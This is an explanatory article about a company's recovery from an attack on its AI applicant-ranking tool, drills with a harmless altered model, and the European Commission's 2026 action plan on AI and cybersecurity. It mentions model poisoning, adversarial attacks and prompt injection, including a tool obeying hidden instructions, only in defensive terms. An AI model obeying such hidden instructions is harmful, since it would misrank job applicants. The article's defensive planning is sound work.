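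Recovery covers every application received since the earliest date the attack could have begun. If that was two months ago, the company has to rank about 8,300 applications again. Recruiters only need to review those where the new result could change an invitation, starting with jobs that are still open. The provider's investigation must also include a risk assessment of the incident and corrective action, which gives the company better information for revisiting its ranking of risks. If detection took ten weeks instead of two months, the company should use ten weeks in its next estimate.

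The company can test these limits in a drill. It could install a harmless altered model on a test system without telling the staff on duty, and measure how long each step takes. A backup that nobody has restored may lack a file the tool needs.

### What the Commission's action plan adds

The European Commission published its action plan on 7 July 2026. As eWeek points out, the plan is a policy roadmap and does not change the AI Act or the other cybersecurity laws. The plan is mostly about attacks that use AI. For poisoning, adversarial attacks and prompt injection, the Commission refers providers to the AI Act.

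The most useful part for the ranking company is probably the guidance that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is to issue from the third quarter of 2026. It should cover protection against AI-powered attacks and take account of smaller companies' needs. The Commission also wants faster patching and better tools for deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first, because AI currently finds them faster than it helps to repair them. A pilot campaign planned for late 2026 would match important open-source projects with sponsors who help maintain them. This could benefit the company indirectly, since its website and database probably depend on such software.

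The plan's two testing projects are of limited use to the company. A secure platform, due in the last quarter of 2026, will let critical infrastructure operators and public authorities test AI as a defensive tool, so the company couldn't use it to check whether its own tool obeys hidden instructions. A separate European evaluation capacity, planned for 2027, will assess general-purpose AI models. Its results, if published, could help the company choose a language model, but the company would still have to test the whole tool.

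Supervisors in some sectors have already gone further. eWeek reports that the European Central Bank instructed the large banks it supervises to submit, by 31 October 2026, plans on AI and cybersecurity that cover faster patching and risks from suppliers. A bank that uses the ranking tool may therefore ask the company how quickly it installs updates and who approves a new model, a year or more before the AI Act's requirements apply to recruitment tools.
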